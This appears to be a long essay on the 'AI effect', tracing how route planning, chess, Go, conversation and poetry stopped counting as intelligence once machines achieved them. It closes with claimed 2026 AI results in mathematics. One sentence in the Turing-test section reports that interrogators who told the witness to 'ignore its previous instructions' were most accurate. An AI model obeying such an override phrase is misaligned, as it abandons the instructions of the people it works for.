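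The most extreme worry, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, is also widespread. In a Quinnipiac poll from the same month, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is fair if any risk counts, but people who are "somewhat concerned" may think the danger remote. Either way, people do not usually express this concern about a technology they consider ordinary.

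### How far the polls can be trusted

Roser compared five American surveys to see how much the wording mattered. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9% of people gave a positive one. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% expected more good than harm from AI. So Pew's 9% does not mean that everyone else is negative. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, regardless of the wording.

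All five surveys used random samples. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer questions online, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample. YouGov's figures deserve less confidence than Pew's or Gallup's because its panel members sign up, although it weights their answers to match the population.

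Two surveys that ask the same question word for word can still get different answers if the questions before it differ. People will probably sound more worried about AI after several questions about layoffs than after questions about medicine. Pew also conducted its surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since done some interviews by telephone. Such differences could easily change a result by two or three points, but they could hardly produce the 14-point jump of 2023.

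A harder problem is that the meaning of "AI" has changed while the question has stayed the same. In December 2022 many people would have thought of voice assistants or film robots. By the summer of 2023 they would have thought of a chatbot that wrote essays, and in 2026 perhaps of one that does a colleague's job. If concern stays at about 52%, it could be that nobody has got used to anything, but it could equally be that people got used to the chatbots of 2023 and now worry just as much about what has come since. Altman supposes that people adjust to wonders in a similar way. A pollster could distinguish these explanations by asking every year about one fixed ability, such as writing a school essay, as well as about AI in general.

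## How a machine's success stops counting as intelligence

The meaning of "AI" was changing long before chatbots, mostly because people stopped using the word for programs that worked. Typically, researchers write a program that does a task that seemed to need intelligence, and once they explain how it works, the method looks mechanical. Companies then build the program into products under another name, while researchers move on to problems they still can't solve. Computer scientists usually describe the AI effect this way. It combines three processes that can also happen separately: a method seems less mysterious once it is explained, successful programs get new names, and the field is left with only the problems it hasn't solved.

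### Route planning from start to finish

Packt's *always one step ahead* gives the route-finding method A* (pronounced "A star") as a classic example of a success that stopped counting as intelligence. It was a novel AI technique in the 1960s and is now "just a commonplace graph search algorithm".

In the late 1960s a group at the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a robot that had to find its own way between rooms. The task seemed to need intelligence because a map usually offers far too many routes to try them all, and a person dismisses most of them at a glance. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a way for a computer to do much the same. For each place n that the program has reached but not yet continued from, it calculates

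f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance travelled to get there and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the distance in a straight line. The program always continues from the place with the lowest f.

Suppose a driver can begin with a 4-mile road to Ashby or a 3-mile road to Barton. The destination is 4 miles from Ashby and 8 miles from Barton in a straight line. Then f is 8 for Ashby and 11 for Barton, so the program continues from Ashby, even though Barton is closer to the start. If the road from Ashby to the destination is 5 miles long, the program has found a 9-mile route. It can stop there, because no road is shorter than a straight line, so any route through Barton must be at least 11 miles. The same reasoning proves that A* finds the shortest route on any map, provided that h never overestimates.

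The program seems to use judgement when it ignores the road beyond Barton, much as an experienced driver would. Once someone explains how the program works, judgement is no longer needed to account for its choice. It added some numbers and picked the smallest total, and what looked like a hunch about Barton was a measurement that anyone could make with a ruler.

Programmers later used A* and related methods in video games and route planners, which few buyers would have thought of as AI. Researchers kept working on the problems A* doesn't solve. A* needs a map, so a robot in a real corridor has to make one first, and then deal with the people who walk into its path.

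Edsger Dijkstra had already published a method for finding shortest paths in 1959, which the usual account of A* leaves out. His method is A* with h, the estimate of remaining distance, set to zero. He presented it as a problem about graphs, or networks of points and lines, and did not mention intelligence. People who now call A* a graph algorithm are classing it with the work most of it came from. AI textbooks still teach A*, and AI lecturers still call it AI. Since satnav buyers never did, it is surprisingly hard to find anyone who changed their mind about whether A* is AI.

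### Explanation takes away the mystery

In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who then ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained to *Wired* that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it "just a computation".

Turing had made the same observation half a century earlier. In a 1948 report, he wrote that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. *Turing's Three Senses of “Emotional”* (Proudfoot, 2014) quotes a stronger version from a 1952 discussion. Turing said that if one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

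He was talking about brains. If he was right, a good enough explanation should make human thought look mechanical too, and a neuroscientist who could follow every step of a chess player's reasoning would be as unimpressed as a programmer reading code. Someone who only wants to keep humans special would think less of the machine but not of the chess player.

Proudfoot argues that Turing thought intelligence depends partly on how a thing strikes an observer, as redness depends partly on how a thing looks. Some observers are better judges than others. A tomato is still red under a blue lamp, even if it doesn't look red, and Turing wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, to judge his imitation game. On this reading, a programmer who has studied the code and sees only arithmetic has become a poor judge, but the machine is no less intelligent than before. This has the awkward consequence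 that people who know less about a machine are better qualified to say whether it thinks.

Sometimes success moves a line of work out of AI. In *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024) gives the example of symbolic mathematics, the kind of software that Vinge said had spared people drudgery. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factorise polynomials and to differentiate and integrate. They made such good progress that the work became part of the study of algorithms.

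James Slagle's 1961 integration program worked rather like a student in an exam, trying one promising substitution after another. By the end of the decade, Robert Risch had found a general procedure that either produces an integral in terms of familiar functions or proves that none exists. This avoided much of the guesswork that had made Slagle's program look intelligent. Anyone who then decided that integration takes less intelligence than they had thought had learned something about integration itself, as well as about computers.

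### Success brings a new name

A program can also lose the name "AI" without anyone deciding that it is unintelligent. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in an essay for Kurzweil's 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that useful discoveries in AI usually became separate specialities with their own names, and that outsiders then asked why AI itself was making so little progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that much advanced AI had come into general use, and that people stop calling something AI once it is useful and common enough.

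The best-known version is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Books by Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit it to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and rely on a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is from October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited it to McCarthy, who had just died. McCarthy may well have said it, but nobody seems to have written it down while he was alive.

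Anonymous versions of the saying were circulating by the early 1980s. In May 1982 one version was "If it's useful, it isn't AI", and by September another was "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI". These are different reasons for denying a program the label, since a program can be useful to people who don't understand it, and researchers understand many programs that have no practical use.

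In her MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), Eve Phillips found commercial reasons for the new names. She conducted more than twenty interviews about the AI companies of the 1980s, many of which sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Some participants said they would no longer call a successful program AI. But most of the companies she studied had disappointed their customers, which gave later founders a good reason to avoid the term.

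Her supervisor, Patrick Winston, was one of those founders. In 1986 he and three others started Ascent Technology, which took no venture capital. Phillips wrote that his connection with MIT's AI laboratory may have put investors off because they were "still scared" of AI. But "AI" would have been a poor description of Ascent's system for assigning Continental Airlines' aircraft to gates, whatever investors thought of the term. The system contained only a small expert system, and fitting it to the airline's other software took a huge amount of work. Delta later used Ascent's software at its Atlanta hub, where it saved the airline $50,000 to $100,000 a day, regardless of whether anyone there believed it could think.

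So the saying partly reverses cause and effect. Successful programs got new names in part because other programs had failed under the old name. Ascent didn't hide its use of artificial intelligence, either. In the late 1990s, its website listed AI among its ingredients, alongside databases and data mining.

The replacement names also suggest that renaming a program need not mean denying its intelligence, since some of them still call it smart or intelligent. According to *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, researchers adopted "knowledge-based systems" in the mistaken belief that the phrase raised fewer philosophical problems. In July 2008, a technology commentator announced in *Artificial Intelligence: Once Again Safe to Use the Term* that it was safe to write "artificial intelligence" again, after years of using "smart software" and "machine intelligence" for fear of a backlash.

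### The field keeps only its failures

The historian Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, called it an "odd paradox" that practical successes of AI were soon absorbed by whatever field found them useful. They became "silent partners" of other methods, and AI researchers were left with "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked".

Whether a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it depends a good deal on how one defines AI. A University at Buffalo collection includes three definitions published in 1971 that give three different answers for route planning. Raphael, one of the inventors of A*, had suggested using the term for whatever computers could not yet be programmed to solve properly. By that definition, route planning stopped being AI when he and his colleagues solved it. Slagle defined AI as the attempt to get machines to behave in ways that we call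 intelligent when people do. Route planning then remains part of AI as long as we think it takes intelligence in a person.

Nilsson, who also worked on A*, wrote of tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and what is normal can change. Once most drivers let an app choose their route, finding the way arguably no longer normally requires human intelligence. A task could therefore stop counting as AI as the product that does it spreads, without anybody revising the definition or noticing the change.

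If problems stop counting as AI once they are solved, AI will look like a failure however much its researchers achieve. A visitor to a hospital ward that sends home everyone who recovers will meet only sick people, and may conclude that the treatment doesn't work. This is the reverse of survivorship bias, because only the failures stay in view.

McCorduck's paradox is less peculiar to AI than it sounds, because researchers in every field work on what they haven't solved. But AI researchers are unusual in having lost credit for problems they did solve, such as route planning and airport scheduling, because companies sold the programs under other names. Physicists still call Newton's laws physics and take credit when a bridge stays up. If companies had sold their programs as AI, researchers could have moved on to harder problems without seeming to have achieved nothing.

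### What Tesler said

Tesler's theorem is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which sounds much like Raphael's definition. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in that form in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who helped develop cut, copy and paste, said this was a misquotation. He wrote in *Adages and Coinages*, a page of his CV, that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970.

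He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must take something other than intelligence. He is the best source on what he meant, but the date rests on his own memory, and the earliest use of the wording in O'Toole's list is from 2017, when Kasparov attributed it to him.

Hofstadter's version implies that a satnav is no longer AI, while Tesler's implies that planning a route never took intelligence, even when a person did it. Someone could easily accept Hofstadter's version and reject Tesler's, by thinking of a satnav as ordinary software while admiring a London taxi driver who has memorised some 25,000 streets. Testing Tesler's claim would therefore mean asking people about both the taxi driver and the satnav, before and after satnavs became common.

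The mention of animals matters because nobody had explained, step by step, how an animal solves a problem. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees strip twigs and use them to fish for termites. Until then, toolmaking had been a standard mark of humankind. Her mentor, Louis Leakey, replied that people would now have to redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human. Goodall's discovery that another species made tools was enough to force this choice on anyone attached to the old definition, even though she had found no mechanism that made toolmaking look like drudgery.

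Long before AI had any successes to explain away, people were also looking for things that only humans could do. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC first broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that speakers on the subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort". They would name some particularly human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, being influenced by sex appeal or smoking a pipe. "I cannot offer any such comfort," he said, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set."

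Turing thought many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they disliked it. Even if people could keep such machines under control by turning off the power, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He pointed out that pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived with both for so long without seeing them get much cleverer.

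The custom Turing described differs from the AI effect in timing. His speakers said in advance that machines would never do some particular thing, so a machine could prove them wrong by doing it. That can't happen to Tesler's people, who decide that a task didn't take intelligence only after a machine has done it. A person could go from the first position to the second by predicting that no machine will write good English and then, when one does, deciding that writing good English never took intelligence.

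### When the label became a selling point

In the late 1980s Ascent had reason to play down its AI, because the label worried investors. Since the 2010s companies have wanted the label. Manufacturers advertise washing machines with AI, and in March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for claiming to use AI in ways that they did not.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its first use, in a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder, and distinguish their work from cybernetics. If Bender is right, researchers and companies have both adopted and dropped the label for financial reasons, so its disappearance from products in the 1990s is not good evidence of what people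 thought about machines.

*The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* recounts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were at Dartmouth and had written some of the first AI programs, preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". If the field had adopted their name, there might have been no AI effect, at least as far as names go, because people who understand the A* algorithm behind a satnav would still agree that it processes complex information.

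The reversal shows that AI does not always get a new name once it succeeds. Chatbots work well enough for more than a billion people to use them, and people still call them AI. The saying attributed to McCarthy described a period when the name "AI" put off customers and investors, and O'Toole acknowledges that the attitude behind the saying may be obsolete.

As late as November 2023, a contributor to a report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center called it a truism that a technology stops being AI once it becomes reliable. The example was machine translation, which was central to AI research in the 1950s and 1960s but had since become so dependable that people no longer discussed it. But translation companies now advertise their products as AI, and chatbots routinely translate, so reliable translation is being called AI again. The same contributor feared that people ask fewer questions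 about a system's biases once it seems ordinary. That could still happen, because people can get used to a system even while they call it AI.

The claim that the field is left with only its failures largely no longer holds either, since it depended on successful work being given new names. AI researchers still move on to unsolved problems, but they now get credit for what works and sometimes for products that contain very little AI.

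The reversal does not change the effect of explanation, because calling a product "AI" no longer commits anyone to thinking it intelligent. A person can pay for an AI subscription and still maintain that it only predicts the next word. Hofstadter's version of the theorem is therefore false today, while Tesler's own version could still be true.

But "it only predicts the next word" is a much weaker explanation than the one for A*. The formula for A* completely explains why the program ignored the road beyond Barton. Next-word prediction describes what developers trained a language model to do, but not how it arrives at a particular answer, which researchers only partly understand. People who dismiss chatbots on these grounds do so before anyone has explained them. Perhaps a rough idea of the mechanism is enough to remove the mystery. If not, Brooks's account doesn't fit this case, and a better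 fit may be Tesler's, in which people had already decided to reserve intelligence for humans and would accept any explanation that let them do so.

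## Chess, Go, conversation and poetry: what was said before and after

If Tesler was right, people should stop thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine has done it. Dated statements from before and after, preferably by the same person, can show whether they did. A forecast alone is not enough, because someone who predicted that no machine would win at Go for a century misjudged how hard Go is, but may not have changed their standard for intelligence.

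Old quotations need checking too. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their sources and found that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best known. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service.

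### Chess

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The next year he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Early AI researchers thought that all intelligent behaviour rested on the same principles, which they could find in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply elsewhere.

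In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only to play chess would ever be able to beat anyone in the world. He thought a program might one day do so, but it would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He added that his opinions might change as AI developed.

IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. By 1997 it examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them using rules its builders had tuned with grandmasters' help. In February 1996 an earlier version won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

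Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a *New York Times* article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he had decided that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. In 1979 he had classed chess with composing music and writing literature, but now he ranked it below them because he thought they required a soul.

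Hofstadter's change of view is an example of the AI effect, but he had a good reason for part of it. He had argued in 1979 that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue was close to beating everyone and plainly lacked general intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, noted that it couldn't answer the question of whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, which is impossible because bishops move diagonally. Hofstadter had to give up either his premise about chess or his belief that Deep Blue wasn't generally intelligent. He was right to give up the premise, but it doesn't follow that chess takes no thought.

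The AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same image to argue the opposite. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter compared thinking to flapping, which is only one way of staying in the air, while McDermott compared it to flying. They could agree on every fact about Deep Blue and still disagree about whether it thinks.

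Davis thought Hofstadter had been right in a deeper sense. He argued that Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, find the machine's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis added that his point would stand even if a later program overcame this ability, as one did a year later. He had at least said in advance that a defeat wouldn't change his mind, but that means Kasparov's victory can't have been much evidence for his view either.

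Simon admitted that he had been wrong about the date and hadn't foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute. But he believed that thinking consists of recognising things and searching selectively, and Deep Blue discarded useless moves without following them up. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," he said. The program he had helped design in the 1950s tried to imitate a grandmaster's reasoning, so if his standard for thinking changed at all, it became easier for a machine to meet.

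In the same article, the philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. Anyone comparing Simon's sentence from 1958 with Searle's remarks from 1996 would think that "people" had changed their standard, though neither man had changed his.

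Kasparov changed his mind about whether Deep Blue was intelligent. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in March 1996, he called its pawn sacrifice in their first game "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. In 2010 he wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. He had learned a good deal about chess programs by then, which fits Rodney Brooks's view that explanation removes the magic, but he had also lost to one publicly.

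A columnist in *Time* called Kasparov's first loss "species-defining" and pointed out that the *New York Times* had reported it only on page A32. The 1997 match got far more coverage, but van Gelder (1997) observed in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that people lost to arcade games and pocket chess machines thousands of times a day and no longer noticed.

### Go

After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?" He suggested the board game Go, or a tax return that didn't lead to an audit. Go may not have been just a replacement for chess, since I. J. Good had argued in *New Scientist* in 1965 that it would be harder to program because its principles were more mysterious and depended more on judgement.

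The most quoted forecast about Go comes from a 1997 *New York Times* article by George Johnson. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told him that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Johnson thought a program would need intuitive knowledge of the kind that is "the hallmark of human intelligence". The article is more useful than most because it includes a claim about Go and intelligence as well as a predicted date.

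In the Taipei Times (2006), Bob Myers, who ran a website about computer Go, estimated that a program took 100 times as long to evaluate a Go position as a chess position and had four times as many moves to consider at every turn. By his reckoning, a computer would need to be about 10²⁷ times as powerful to play Go by the methods of chess programs. That is roughly 90 doublings, which at 18 months each would take 135 years, until about 2141. (The newspaper printed 10²⁷ as 1,027, which doesn't fit his conclusion.)

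Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, ten years after Myers's estimate. Its developers had trained one neural network on human games to suggest promising moves, improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another network to judge who was winning. The program searched only the lines that looked worthwhile. Myers's estimate was for chess methods, so AlphaGo's win didn't refute it, but it was a poor guide to when a computer would win.

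In 2002 the computer scientist Danny Hillis had suggested that Go might be the "fruit fly for studying intuition", as chess had been for logic. ChessBase's *Forget chess* said brute force was far more likely to win first. Hillis was closer, since the program that won did so largely by learning to recognise good positions, much as Johnson had said it would have to. People who had made Go a test of intuition therefore had less excuse for dismissing the result than they'd had with Deep Blue.

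Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He later recalled thinking of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until its 37th move in the second game persuaded him that it was creative. Commentators had at first taken that move for a mistake. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version in 2017 and said that AlphaGo had gone from playing like a human to playing like a god. Both men raised their opinion of the machine after it succeeded, the reverse of the AI effect. Perhaps this is because they judged it by its moves, and knowing how the program worked didn't make them easier to answer.

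Johnson, by contrast, moved from intuition to feeling, though he had never said that intuition was all there was to intelligence. In a 2016 article that Deccan Herald reprinted, he described Lee after the match, holding his consolation prizes and saying that the contest had shown his own weaknesses "but not the weakness of humanity". "Regret, enjoy — these words do not compute," Johnson wrote.

Another complaint about game-playing programs was that they could do only one thing. Around 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that such machines couldn't "transfer their brilliance" to other domains. Her example was a program that had mastered an Atari game but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the interviewer asked whether this was still true now that a language model had solved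 an old problem in mathematics. Mitchell replied that a model trained on everything may not need to transfer anything, and that she didn't know how to talk about transfer in that case. She was willing to call the mathematics creative, but she hadn't replaced transfer with another test.

### Conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. In the version now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

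Philosophers rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass by looking up its answers, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build it, but Block only needed to show that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence. In 1990 Robert French argued that the test was too hard, because a machine could be intelligent and still fail for lack of a human body and upbringing. Someone who repeats either argument today isn't changing the standard because a machine has met it.

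Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, began with a simpler test in which the interrogator talks to only one witness. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. The next year, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), they reported figures of 54% and 67% and called the result a pass. GPT-4 still did worse than people, so whether it passed depended on whether the standard was human performance or chance.

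Jones and Bergen's 2025 trial avoided that problem by returning to Turing's arrangement, with a person and a machine in every game. They had already declared that a machine had passed, so making the test harder counts as moving the goalposts, but they had good reasons, and the machines passed again. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted with the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

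When the models used that persona, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Without the persona, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, scored 23%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 21%. Guessing would have given every system about 50%, so it can't explain ELIZA's 23% or GPT-4.5's 73%. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified them correctly only 64% and 62% of the time.

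In a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 scored 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The interrogators were still ordinary people who were offered no prize for being right. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate, so a practised interrogator might do much better.

Turing's sample questions included a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet, but in 2025 interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the best clues that a witness was human was that it didn't know something. Turing had foreseen part of this, and suggested that the machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being identified.

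Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate, because computers have become so good at logic and numbers. If so, people would be defining themselves by the tasks machines can't yet do. But nobody ran the same experiment in 1950, and interrogators then might also have preferred small talk to chess.

Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* said that the result sounded significant and asked, "But how, exactly?" In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that a machine passing the test "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that it increasingly measures humanlikeness. He and Jones had already referred to the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" in October 2023, when GPT-4 still fell short, so their doubts about it did not begin when a machine passed.

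Brian Christian, a writer who had played the human in a Turing test competition, wrote in 2011 that the test to watch would be the one held the year after a machine first passed. He expected people to keep the test, try to get better at it, and come back "More human than ever".

### Poetry

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, set the most famous condition in a lecture in June 1949. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. A poem's quality alone could not satisfy him. He required feelings as well as a sonnet in 1949, contrary to the claim that sceptics only added that demand later.

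Turing replied in 1950 that, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, who we assume by convention can think. He proposed asking the poet questions instead, such as whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so they meet Turing's version of the condition, but nobody knows how to test whether they meet Jefferson's.

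Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) tested whether readers could tell AI poems from human ones. They took five poems by each of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five short poems ChatGPT-3.5 produced in the style of each. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. According to Nature Asia, the five poems that readers were least likely to judge human were all by real poets. In a second experiment, readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI ones more highly.

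Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, examined the poems and was appalled. One of the Chaucer imitations was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Nearly all the others had regular metre, and most had four-line stanzas with one of two rhyme schemes. A simple rule based on stanza and rhyme could sort about 88% of the collection correctly. Anyone who knew what to look for could therefore tell the poems apart easily, but the readers didn't know. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, though the more experienced readers did not do measurably better.

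Davis agreed with Porter and Machery that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disputes that the poor quality of human taste "much dents the import of this result". That is right if the question is whether machines can write poems that most people enjoy, but not if it is whether they can write good ones. Critics distrusted ordinary readers' judgment of quality long before AI. Davis cites an experiment that I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students who didn't know who had written the poems praised bombast and sneered at a sonnet by John Donne.

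Davis wrote in 1996 that Deep Blue had no idea of talking about poetry, and in 2024 he complained about a program that could write it. But he had never said that writing poetry would make a program intelligent, so this isn't a change of standard either.

In a later study, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had expert writers compare short prose passages by people and by AI, both imitating well-known authors, without knowing which was which. The experts strongly preferred the human writing when the AI had only ordinary instructions, but they preferred the AI's writing after the team trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. Because the judges were experts, the result can't be attributed to amateur readers, but the study tested only prose, and imitation is only one part of writing well.

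Hofstadter said in 1996 that he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, and by 2023 he thought something like this was under way. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview, he listed the supposedly unreachable goals that computers had reached, from chess and Go to translation and "even writing poetry", and called it traumatic when one's core beliefs start to collapse. He reasoned that if a chatbot's words track the world consistently enough, they have meaning, and that this implies ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness behind them. He no longer looked for another task to replace poetry. The Decoder (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities, but a system could be unreliable and still think, as people do.

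### The statements side by side

These speakers are a biased sample, because reporters seek out people with strong views and a change of mind makes a good story. The table can show that each kind of response occurs, but not how common each one is.

| Task | Claim before | Result | Claim after | Same speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and colleagues, 1958: a chess machine would reach the core of human intellect | Deep Blue won a game in 1996 and a match in 1997 | Simon, 1996: Deep Blue thinks | Yes, and he held firm |
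| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | As above | Hofstadter, 1996: chess doesn't require thought | Yes, and he moved |
| Chess | Kasparov, 1996, after one loss: a first glimpse of AI | Deep Blue won the 1997 match | Kasparov, 2010: as intelligent as an alarm clock | Yes, and he moved |
| Go | Johnson, 1997: Go needs the hallmark of human intelligence | AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in 2016 | Johnson, 2016: words like "regret" do not compute | Yes, and he partly moved |
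| Go | Lee, as he later recalled: merely a machine | As above | Lee: AlphaGo is creative | Yes, and he moved towards the machine |
| Conversation | Jones and Bergen, 2023: the test has known limits as a test of intelligence | GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of games in 2025 | Bergen, 2026: it increasingly measures humanlikeness | Yes, with little change |
| Poetry | Jefferson, 1949: a sonnet must come from felt emotion | Readers preferred ChatGPT's poems in 2024 | None, as he died in 1961 | No later statement |
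| Poetry | Hofstadter, 1996: literature requires a soul | Chatbots were writing poetry by 2023 | Hofstadter, 2023: core beliefs are collapsing | Yes, and he moved towards the machine |

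## Mathematics in 2026: from proving theorems to understanding them

Between May and November 2026, AI solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics. A comparable change in chess took forty years, from Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer champion to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Leading mathematicians responded that solving problems was only ever a means to understanding. Many people had written about whether this is true before the results came out, so readers can check whether the response was new.

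### From one conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people were soon arguing about how much of the work was human.

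On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration accusing AI companies of harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The winners wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the number at 722 manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that *Quanta* described 377 results, most of which had taken a single prompt. The results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts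 had managed to understand this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

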